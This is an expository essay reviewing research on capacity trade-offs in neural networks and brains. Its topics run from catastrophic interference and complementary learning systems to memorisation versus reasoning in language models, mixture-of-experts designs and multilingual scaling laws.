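In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the ability to do the first. People don't forget how to add one when they learn to add two, so such networks seemed to be poor models of human memory.

A network with two parameters shows what goes wrong. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs and the parameters *w*₁ and *w*₂ both start at 0. It has to learn fact A, that inputs of 1 and 1 give 2, and fact B, that inputs of 1 and 0 give 0. Training on A alone raises both parameters to 1. Training on B alone then lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because *w*₂ has no effect when its input is 0. The network now gets B right, but its answer for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

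Parameters of 0 and 2 would have satisfied both facts, and the network would have approached those values if the trainer had kept alternating between A and B. So the network had room for both facts, and the loss came from the order of training, which makes it closer to damage than to a strict trade-off.

A and B interfered because both depend on *w*₁. If A had used only *w*₁ and B only *w*₂, neither could have disturbed the other, but learning A would not have helped with B. A network generalises by using the same parameters for different cases, so it can't avoid all interference by giving each case its own parameters.

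In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this problem to explain why the brain has both a hippocampus and a neocortex. In their theory, called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, while the neocortex learns slowly, using patterns that overlap a lot. The hippocampus replays its memories to the neocortex, mixed in with other experience, so that the neocortex can learn new facts without losing old ones. For example, training a network only on penguins damages what it has already learned about birds, but it can learn that penguins don't fly if the training keeps including other birds.

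Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, describe the underlying conflict as one between learning quickly and preserving existing knowledge. They add that the fast system can also help with generalisation. For example, someone who saw a new acquaintance eat oatmeal yesterday can guess from that one memory what the acquaintance will eat today.

Having two systems removes most of the conflict but requires extra storage and time for replay. Developers can do something similar by keeping old training data and mixing it with the new, although language models can still lose abilities during fine-tuning.

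### When copying memories does harm

Earlier models of complementary learning systems mostly modeled a perfectly reliable world, where more replay is always better. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) studies a noisy world instead.

The model has three networks. The teacher represents the environment. It turns 100 input numbers into one output by a fixed rule, usually with random noise added. The student represents the neocortex. It has the same form as the teacher, but its 100 parameters start at zero and it must learn the rule from examples. The notebook represents the hippocampus. It has 2,000 units and stores each example after one exposure, as a random pattern of 100 active units.

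In the main simulations, the teacher produces 100 examples, and the notebook stores them all and replays them repeatedly to train the student. Sun and colleagues tracked how well the student reproduced the old examples and how well it predicted new ones.

Without noise, more replay improved both the student's performance on old examples and its predictions for new ones. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, more replay kept improving performance on the old examples, but predictions for new ones improved at first and then got worse. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, almost any replay did harm.

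The reason is that a student can reproduce noisy examples exactly only by fitting the noise. Suppose the true rule is to add two inputs, so both parameters should be 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give 2. Inputs of 1 and 0.9 should give 1.9, but noise changes this to 2. The only parameters that reproduce both examples exactly are 2 and 0. Given new inputs of 0 and 1, a student with those parameters predicts 0 when the answer is 1, so an error of 0.1 in one example leads to an error of 1. If the parameters start at zero and are trained gradually, they soon reach about 1.05 and 1.00, which is a much better solution, and then drift towards 2 and 0 at less than a thousandth of the speed.

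Sun and colleagues therefore propose that replay should stop when more of it would make predictions about new cases worse. The student can't measure its error on future cases, but it can hold back about a tenth of the stored examples and stop when its error on those starts to rise. How fast the student learns at first is another clue, since it learns predictable relationships more quickly. Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain literally sets memories aside for testing, and they don't know what it does instead.

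With this rule, the student generalises nearly as well as possible but reproduces the original examples imperfectly, while the notebook still stores them. In the paper's example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds can swim and that fresh strawberries are sweet. It shouldn't learn that her father's shirt was the colour of the strawberries; that detail can stay in the hippocampus as a memory of the day. An arbitrary but reliable fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, is still worth copying to the neocortex.

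The benefit of a second system depends on the amount of data. Sun and colleagues compared the full model with a student trained on each example only once, and with a notebook that predicted each new case from the nearest stored example. The notebook alone did worst, because with 100 inputs a new case is rarely close to any old one. The student alone did worse than the full model when data were limited but fairly predictable, and the gap was largest when there were about as many examples as parameters. With plenty of data, the notebook was hardly needed. This conflict is much like the bias-variance trade-off, and more data reduces it. A larger student can also help if part of the "noise" is really a pattern that is too complex for a small student or depends on inputs the small student doesn't receive.

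The theory might explain why damage to the hippocampus spares older memories more than recent ones in some studies but impairs both equally in others. Predictable memories would have moved to the neocortex, while unpredictable ones would have stayed in the hippocampus. But nobody has a good way to measure how predictable the material in those studies was, so the theory can be matched only loosely to their results. Sun and colleagues also note that some machine-learning methods fit every training example exactly and still generalise well, so even a single network may not always face a conflict between the two.

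### Why sharing limits how many tasks run at once

People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't do two long sums in their heads at once. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues think this limit comes from tasks sharing representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things such as colours.

*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) describes an example with three inputs (colour, shape and texture) and three kinds of response (saying a word, pressing a key and pointing). Pairing each input with each response makes nine tasks. Two tasks can't run at the same time if they share an input or a response, so no network can do more than three at once.

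One way to build the network is to give each task its own representation of its input, which requires nine sets of units. It can then name a colour, press a key for a shape and point according to a texture, all at the same time. Six such groups of three tasks can run together, as can 18 of the 36 possible pairs.

The other way is to have three sets of units, one per input, and connect each set to all three responses. This network learns faster, because practice at naming colours also improves the colour representation that the other two colour tasks use. But it can do only one task at a time. If it has to name a colour and press a key for a shape at the same time, the colour units also affect which key it presses, because they are connected to the keys for another task.

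How much sharing matters depends on which tasks the network has learned.

| Tasks learned | Most at once with sharing | Most at once without sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour–word, shape–key, texture–point | 3 | 3 |
| The same three and colour–key | 2 | 3 |
| All nine | 1 | 3 |

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, turned this into a general rule. They represented each task as a dot and drew a line between any two tasks that interfere, directly or through a third task. The most tasks a network can do at once is the size of the largest group of dots with no lines between them. The researchers trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each, and the rule predicted almost perfectly how many tasks each network could do at once with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

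The largest group contains only tasks that happen to be compatible, whereas an animal has to deal with whatever comes up. Suppose each pair of tasks has a probability *p* of interfering, independently of the other pairs. Then the probability that *k* tasks can all run together is

(1 − *p*)^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2),

because *k* tasks form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. If *p* is 0.1, five tasks can run together about 35 per cent of the time, but ten can do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

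Petri and colleagues conclude that making a network larger doesn't relax the trade-off. The largest group of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the network, but the expected number of compatible tasks in a random selection grows much more slowly. However, their larger networks have more inputs, responses and tasks, not more units for the same tasks. Extra units can remove the limit if they give each task its own representation. But 100 inputs and 100 responses would then need 10,000 sets of units instead of 100, and the network would lose the faster learning that comes from sharing representations.

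*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) found the same conflict in a deeper network that controlled a simulated drone over an ocean. The drone received a location and a camera image, and had to report the position or the type of an object, such as a whale or a boat. That made four tasks, and the drone could do at most two at once. The more units the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the more mistakes it made when it did two tasks together. In another experiment, networks that practised two tasks at once developed more separate representations and learned more slowly, although every network saw the same examples. This is good evidence of a trade-off at a fixed budget. Some interference remained even when the tasks shared no units, so sharing wasn't the only cause.

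The simplest way around the limit is to do one task after another, which takes time. Sagiv and colleagues worked out when shared representations are better despite this delay. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, or *C* points less if the task had to wait. Half the time there is one task to do, and half the time there are two. Over the whole period, separate representations give a fraction *r* of the correct answers that shared ones give. Sharing is better as long as *C* is less than 3(1 − *r*). If slow learning brings *r* down to 0.8, that threshold is 0.6. Over a longer period, separate representations have time to catch up, and when *r* reaches 0.95, they are better if *C* is more than 0.15. This fits the way driving takes all of a learner's attention but leaves an experienced driver free to talk.

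Ravi and colleagues mention in a footnote that several copies of a trained network can each do a different task, although this takes more memory and computation. Three copies of the shared network in the example contain nine sets of units, as many as the network with separate representations, but a developer has to train only one copy. A brain can't copy a trained circuit, so it has to choose between learning quickly and doing several things at once, while a machine can do both if its owner pays for the extra hardware.

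### Why people can keep so few things in mind

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller noticed that people can remember only about seven digits and reliably tell apart only about seven tones. He suspected the similarity was a coincidence. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that both limits are the downside of having representations that people can reuse and combine.

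Combining representations saves a lot of learning. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions, a mind needs only 30 representations to describe any of 1,000 possible objects, including ones it has never seen. This becomes difficult with two objects at once, because a red circle and a blue square activate the same four representations ("red", "blue", "circle" and "square") as a blue circle and a red square. Keeping track of which features belong together is called the binding problem.

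Similar things also tend to have similar representations. This lets someone who knows that red berries are poisonous be wary of orange ones, but it can also lead them to confuse red with orange. In a simulation by Frankland and colleagues, this overlap limited capacity even when the features of each item were correctly bound together. Without overlap, the simulated mind could identify any item in a set of 256. With a lot of overlap, it did no better than if it could tell about eight items apart, however large the set was.

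*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for a simplified case. In this case, a network treats two items as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and *b* is the fraction of all items within that distance of a typical item. The network receives two items and then a third, the probe.

In the identification test, the probe is one of the two items, and the network has to identify which one. It always answers correctly unless the other item also counts as similar to the probe, which happens with probability *b*. It then guesses and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 1 − *b*/2.

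In the generalisation test, the probe is a new item, and the network must choose which of the two items is closer to it. If exactly one of them counts as similar to the probe, that one must be closer. This happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise the network guesses, so its overall probability of being right is ½ + *b*(1 − *b*).

When *b* is close to 0, identification is nearly perfect but generalisation is no better than chance. When *b* is ½, generalisation is at its best, and both scores are 75 per cent. With *n* items instead of two, the probability of identifying the right one is

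[1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ] / (*nb*).

If *b* stays at ½, accuracy is 47 per cent for four items, 25 per cent for eight and 12.5 per cent for sixteen. Beyond a few items, doubling the number of items roughly halves the accuracy.

The formulas describe a network with a single representation of limited precision. A network with two could score nearly 100 per cent on identification by using one where *b* is close to 0, and 75 per cent on generalisation by using one where *b* is ½. It would need more storage and a way to detect which test it faced. The conflict also depends on noise. Frankland and colleagues explain in a footnote that it disappears when there is no noise, but a minute amount brings it back. In an earlier version of their simulation, the only noise was the computer's rounding error. So the limit doesn't follow from logic alone, although any physical machine will have some noise.

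Nurisso and colleagues also looked for the conflict in a standard image-recognition network. They trained it on photographs of birds to name the species and to judge which of two species was more closely related to a third, and they varied how much the training rewarded each task. As the weight on relatedness increased, the network got better at judging it and worse at naming species. This is what we would expect from a trade-off at a fixed budget, since the network's design didn't change.

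The evidence that the same conflict sets the limit in people is less direct. Frankland and colleagues built a model with representations based on measurements of human sight and hearing. Its recall was almost perfect for up to three or four coloured squares and fell steeply beyond that, as people's does, and its limit for tones was close to the human one. But the human results were already known, and other theories could fit them too. *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, by Sathe, Pavlick and Frank, explores whether the limit comes from how a brain learns to manage its working memory.

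People can get around the limit by learning a dedicated representation for a familiar combination, such as reading four digits as a year. With enough practice, some people have recalled 100 random digits. But this training takes a long time, and it doesn't help with combinations they haven't practised.

### Tests in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are AI systems that answer questions about images, often make mistakes in scenes with several objects, even when the objects are just a few coloured shapes. These models have billions of parameters, which suggests that capacity doesn't depend on size alone. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) attributes the mistakes to the binding problem, and argues that giving every combination of features its own representation would fix them but make the models generalise less well. According to Frankland and colleagues,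 the models in that study had limits as strict as those of people who have to answer at a glance.

People can avoid binding errors by looking at one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also works for AI. The researchers first examined how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, represents coloured letters. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar representations, as they would if the model combined separate features. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mostly to wrong objects that were green or Ts, which is where interference should occur.

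They then fine-tuned one version of the model to answer immediately and another to list each object's position, shape and colour before answering. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects, but when there were several targets, which should have made the search easier, only the version that listed objects still did well. In a counting task, both trained on images with up to 10 objects. On images with 11 to 15, the version that listed objects did well, while the other's accuracy fell to zero for the larger numbers.

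The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a list of positions, shapes and colours gives a model much more to learn from than a single number does. Haputhanthri and colleagues found similar results in two other models, but all three were fairly small. Both methods also counted objects poorly in real photographs. The experiments don't show whether a much larger model would still need to process objects one at a time.

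There is better evidence that listing objects changes which parts of an image a model attends to. In Molmo, another open model, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote out their positions. When researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to another, the model tended to write the second object's position.

Working through objects in sequence lets a model keep its reusable representations and avoid many binding errors, but it is slower. To report that a scene of 50 objects contains no green T, the model has to describe all 50, while answering immediately takes one word.

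## Whether memorising and reasoning compete inside language models

A language model uses the same parameters to store facts and to work out answers, so learning one could interfere with the other. A model that has memorised that 12 + 35 is 47 can give the answer without knowing how to add. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, lists the trade-off between reciting text and reasoning as one of the field's fundamental problems.

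Memorising could hold reasoning back by using capacity that reasoning needs. It could also give the model an easy way to reduce its training errors before it has learned the underlying rule.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. To count the bits a model has stored, they need training data that contains a known number of bits and that the model can't work out for itself.

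Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, nearly all picked at random from fixed lists. With 300 universities on the list, storing which one a person attended takes about 8.2 bits. They calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored from its accuracy. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

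Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads). Each token was picked at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. The researchers measured how much a model had stored by how much it shortened the description of its training data. As they added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 complete strings. Using 32 binary digits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

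The two estimates are fairly close, given that they count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about its data. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, which the model has to extract from English sentences whose wording varies.

A model with one billion parameters could therefore hold about 2 billion bits of facts (250 megabytes) or 3.6 billion bits of random strings (450 megabytes). An invented person takes roughly 50 bits, including the name, so 2 billion bits could describe about 40 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li think English Wikipedia and all English textbooks would take 14 billion bits, about seven times as much.

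Real models probably store less, because many facts appear only a few times in their training data, among much other text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each fact. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. So part of the loss came from how the models learned rather than from a lack of capacity.

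Facts clearly compete with one another for space, but reasoning may need much less of it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested language models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year in which an institution was founded. Storing a year that could be any of 500 takes about 9 bits, whatever the model's design. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no evidence that newer ones knew more for their size than older ones. Yet Li notes that on general benchmarks a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Developers have evidently found ways to fit more skill into the same number of parameters, and by Li's account this leaves more room for facts.

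### Small models that could do only one

The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025). Barron and White trained four small models, which read and wrote one character at a time, on two tasks, first separately and then together. One task was adding and subtracting single digits. They withheld four of the 200 possible problems (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5) to see whether a model could work them out, and tried each one ten times. The other task was memorising 50 statements about capital cities.

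| Parameters in the arithmetic test | Withheld problems right, arithmetic only | Capitals right, capitals only | Withheld problems right, both tasks | Capitals right, both tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

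No model succeeded at both memorising and learning the rule. Barron and White conclude that a small model has to learn the rule because it lacks the capacity to memorise, while a larger model can memorise and so never needs the rule.

The numbers don't fit that explanation well. The 196 training problems each have one of 19 possible answers, so memorising all of them takes about 830 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could hold 2,900 bits, though the ratio may not apply to a model this small, since Morris and colleagues' smallest had 80,000 parameters. The smallest model here had also learned very little of the rule. With numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and 4.75 per cent of the new subtractions.

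The joint training is weak evidence too. The three larger models had already failed the withheld problems when they trained on arithmetic alone, so adding the capitals couldn't make them worse at those. Only the smallest model could solve the withheld problems after training on arithmetic alone, and it lost that ability when the capitals were added. Its scores on ordinary addition and subtraction also fell below 40 per cent, as one would expect from a model with too little capacity for both tasks.

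Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, offer a better explanation: memorising and finding the rule are in a race. They trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models saw half of the possible problems and had to solve the other half. Song and Ye measured how long each model took to do this and how long it took to memorise the same number of random answers.

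Small models found the rule without memorising first, even when they had more than enough room to memorise. Larger models memorised first and solved the new problems only later, a delay known as grokking. The time needed to memorise depended on *f*, the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill, and was roughly

12.07 × e^(11.11*f*)

passes through the data. Data that would fill half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, while data that would fill a tenth takes about 37. So a large model can memorise a small dataset long before it finds the rule. Song and Ye could predict only roughly the size at which the delay would begin, but their account explains why a bigger model might look worse at reasoning when it has only been tested early.

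Memorising made these models learn the rule later, but did not replace it. Barron and White's largest model never learned the rule, even after 1.5 million training steps, but training put very little pressure on it to do so because it had more than 50,000 parameters for every problem in its training data.

Large language models are in the opposite position. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. That text takes up about 7 terabytes, but at 3.6 bits per parameter the model could store only 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in 2,000. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised it until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they began to generalise and retained less about particular passages. So the failure in *Too Big to Think* may carry over to a small set of examples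 that a large model is trained on repeatedly, but not to most of its training text.

### Memorising while learning

A model can recall a sentence without having memorised it. A German speaker and an English speaker can both recite a paragraph of German, but the German speaker can guess much of it from knowing the language. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use this example to motivate a stricter measure. They train a model with a given string in its data and again without it. The lowest error the model reaches without the string measures how well it can predict the string from the rest of its data. They count only a reduction below that error as memorisation. If the lowest error without the string is 0.5 and the error with it is 0.4, the memorisation score is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20 per cent.

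Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages so that the researchers would know every rule of the grammar. They report mainly on Mistral-7B. By the time it was best at predicting new strings, it had memorised nearly all its training strings if the language was hard to predict, and a sizeable share of them if the language was more predictable. Further training improved its predictions of the training strings but made its predictions of new ones worse.

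Ghosh and colleagues observed that ordinary training produces memorisation and learning together, and they call some memorisation unavoidable. Another of their experiments suggests that much of the memorisation is unnecessary. When they temporarily left out the strings the model already predicted best, it memorised less and predicted new strings at least as well as before, with less training. Ordinary training had therefore left room to improve one without worsening the other. Giving the model more strings, up to 1,024, also improved its predictions and reduced memorisation. Gan and colleagues report that deleting duplicate passages from the training data similarly improves generalisation and makes models recite less.

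### Wrong answers that do no harm

If memorising disrupted reasoning, a model that memorised false sums should become worse at adding. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. For example, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By the end of training, the models gave nearly all the wrong answers they had been taught, but still solved nearly all new sums correctly.

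After about 4,000 training steps, the model answered almost all of the mislabelled sums correctly, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It began learning the wrong answers after about step 5,000.

Du and colleagues then looked inside the trained model, which processes each sum in a series of layers. On mislabelled sums, they could read the correct first digit from an intermediate layer about half the time, and the memorised wrong digit only about a tenth of the time. The model was still doing the addition, but by the next layer it had switched almost completely to the wrong digit.

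A second task involved questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, a model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on. When Du and colleagues erased the traces of Drew from the model's internal activity, it also became worse at giving a wrong answer it had memorised, even though repeating that answer doesn't require identifying Drew. The model had built its memorisation on top of the steps it used for reasoning.

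This is good evidence that some memorisation can coexist with reasoning, but the model had to memorise very little relative to its capacity. The 2,000 wrong answers contain roughly 25,000 bits, and a model of this design has around 3 million parameters, enough to store millions of bits. Du and colleagues tried error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and acknowledge that generalisation eventually collapses when more of the answers are wrong.

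### When memorising helps with new cases

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman proved that a learner may have to memorise in order to be as accurate as possible on new cases. His theorem is about classification, such as naming the animal in a photograph. It assumes that the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of all cases. Some of these kinds will appear only once in the training data, and the learner can't distinguish them from flukes. If it memorises none of these single examples, it will do worse on the kinds that recur.

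Suppose that 10 per cent of future cases belong to kinds that appeared once in training, and that there are ten possible labels. A learner that remembers each single example, and recognises new cases like it, could label all of these cases correctly. A learner that ignores the examples and guesses would label a tenth of them correctly, so its overall accuracy would be 9 percentage points lower.

The benefit disappears if rare kinds are too uncommon to matter, or if the learner can work out their labels from common ones. Arithmetic meets the second condition, since the rule for 12 + 35 also covers sums nobody has written down. Capital cities have to be memorised, because knowing France's doesn't help with Mongolia's. Much of language is in between, with irregular verbs and idioms that a speaker has to remember. A model that didn't memorise such material would generalise less well.

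### Removing what a model has memorised

A more direct way to look for competition is to remove what a trained model has memorised and test how its other abilities change. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* with OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

To find and remove memorised passages, Merullo and colleagues split the parameters in three layers into components, ranked the components by how much a slight change to each one raises the model's errors on average, and removed those with the least effect. Changing a component that does general work raises errors on many kinds of text. If a component serves only one memorised passage, errors rise sharply on that passage and hardly at all elsewhere, so it seems to make almost no difference when averaged over a large sample of text.

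The edited model could complete only 3.4 per cent of the training passages it had previously recited word for word. The table shows how much of its original score it kept on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
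| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model could still reason logically after losing memorised material, so memory and logic rely largely on different parts of the model. This fits with Du and colleagues' results, in which memorised answers relied on the steps used for reasoning but the reasoning didn't rely on memorised answers.

Arithmetic is harder to classify. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning steps as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or specialised machinery for exact calculation, and Merullo and colleagues' results don't show which. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts much more than common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

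If the memories had been crowding out reasoning, removing them might have improved reasoning. Some logic scores did rise, by up to 6 per cent, but others fell by a similar amount. The test was limited, though, because nobody retrained the model afterwards, so it had no chance to use the freed space. The clearest gain was in an image-recognition network that had trained with random labels on 10 per cent of its pictures. Removing its memories raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Memorising wrong labels had somewhat harmed this network, but not Du and colleagues' addition model.

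### Different needs for size and data

Even if memories and reasoning can coexist in a finished model, a developer with a fixed computing budget may have to favour one of them. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

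Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. They tested the models on factual questions and on programming, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. Factual knowledge benefited more from extra parameters, and programming more from extra data, probably because facts are hard to compress, while a model can apply one learned programming rule to many programs.

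The difference could have come from the training data, which contained about three times as much factual material as code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the proportions. Each skill needed more parameters as its share of the data grew, but facts still needed more than code when their shares were equal. They could run this check only at the smallest budget.

The trade-off is real at a fixed compute budget, since no single split between model size and data is best for both skills. But it is probably mild, because a larger budget allows for both more parameters and more data, and the exact split may matter less for large models. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that code is an imperfect proxy for reasoning.

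A design called a mixture of experts changes this choice, because it lets a model have a very large number of parameters while using only a fraction of them, its active parameters, on any one token. An ordinary, or dense, network uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

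In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra experts help memory and reasoning equally. In the memory task, models had to learn a made-up phone book. The number of entries a model could learn depended on its total parameters, whatever share of them was active. One model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. In the reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50. Performance improved clearly with more active parameters but only a little with more experts.

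Jelassi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, based on simplified one-layer networks. To memorise 100 times as many examples, a dense network needs about 100 times as many active parameters, but a mixture of experts needs only about ten times as many, because its router just has to send each example to the expert that stores it. Finding a path means combining many pieces of information at once, and if each expert is too narrow to do that, adding more experts doesn't help.

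Models trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text gave similar results. Their factual scores followed total parameters, while scores in mathematics and common sense depended more on active parameters. Li found the same pattern in publicly released mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in their factual knowledge, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters.

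Jelassi and colleagues' models improved less in reasoning than in memory, but their reasoning didn't get worse. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a decline. They trained models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept improving answers to trivia questions, but beyond a certain number it made the models worse at school-level mathematics problems. The models did best at mathematics with about 20 tokens per parameter, which for this amount of text means about 6 billion parameters. Neither further training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) nor extra computation while answering eliminated this decline.

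This is the strongest evidence here that improving a language model's memory can weaken its reasoning, but a lack of capacity can't be the cause. The larger model could match the smaller one's mathematical performance by not using its extra experts. The loss must come from how training uses the extra parameters when data are limited, which is similar to what happened in Song and Ye's race. With more text or more active parameters, mathematical performance should start to decline only at a larger model size.

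### Keeping facts outside the model

A model doesn't have to store every fact if it can look them up. Developers can connect it to a search engine or a database and insert the retrieved text before the question. The 7 terabytes of training text are too much for an 8-billion-parameter model to memorise, but they fit on a single hard drive. Pairing a model with an external store resembles the division of labour between the neocortex and the hippocampus.

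Merullo and colleagues' edited model had lost many of its facts but still answered nearly as well as before when the relevant text came with the question. This suggests that supplying relevant text could work well as a substitute for memorised facts.

In that test, though, the researchers had already chosen the right text. A model that searches for itself has to detect gaps in its knowledge, choose what to search for, and recognise bad sources, all of which require some stored knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a drug interaction is unlikely to search for it. Facts that matter in combination are also harder to look up than single facts, because the model has to find them all and consider them together.

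Searching is also slower. If a question is 20 words long and the answer, a founding year, is in a 5,000-word article, the model has to process about 250 times as much text as it would to answer from memory, to obtain about 9 bits of information. Storing a fact in the parameters is likely to use less compute if thousands of users ask about it every day, but looking it up makes more sense if it comes up once a year.

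## Whether training for one ability costs an AI system others

Developers want a single model to handle many languages, interpret pictures, solve problems, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Training a model of a given size for any of these abilities could make it worse at something it could already do. If the cause is limited capacity, a larger model should lose less. If the cause is missing data, training the same model on more or better examples should reverse the loss. If the cause is the training method, a different method should avoid the loss without a larger model.

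### Adding languages

A model of fixed size that trains on more and more languages eventually gets worse at each one, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Adding a few languages often helps, especially when a language has little training text, because the model can reuse what it learned from the others.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the curse as part of 774 training experiments, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe it with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For each language,

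loss = *L*₀ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β,

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens in that language, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponent φ came out at 0.11. Because it is positive, more languages require more parameters. The exponent ψ was −0.04, and because it is negative, each language needs slightly less text of its own as others join it.

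By this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them needs 1.4 times as many parameters and about 3.8 times as much computation. The model also needs 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 per cent less per language. Languages do compete for capacity, but enlarging one model takes fewer parameters and less computation than building four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, which would require four times as much of both.

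Languages that share a script, such as Latin or Cyrillic, interfered with each other less in training than languages that don't. English was among the five most helpful languages to train alongside for 19 of 30 languages. Often one language helped another but not the reverse, unless the two shared both a family and a script.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding more languages to the training data barely worsened a model's English. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. When rare languages received a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675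 to 2.707. They attribute this rise to the lower quality of much of the text in rare languages and to the model's limited capacity.

This result conflicts less with the scaling law than it seems to, because Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the training, whereas the rarest languages get very little in natural proportions.

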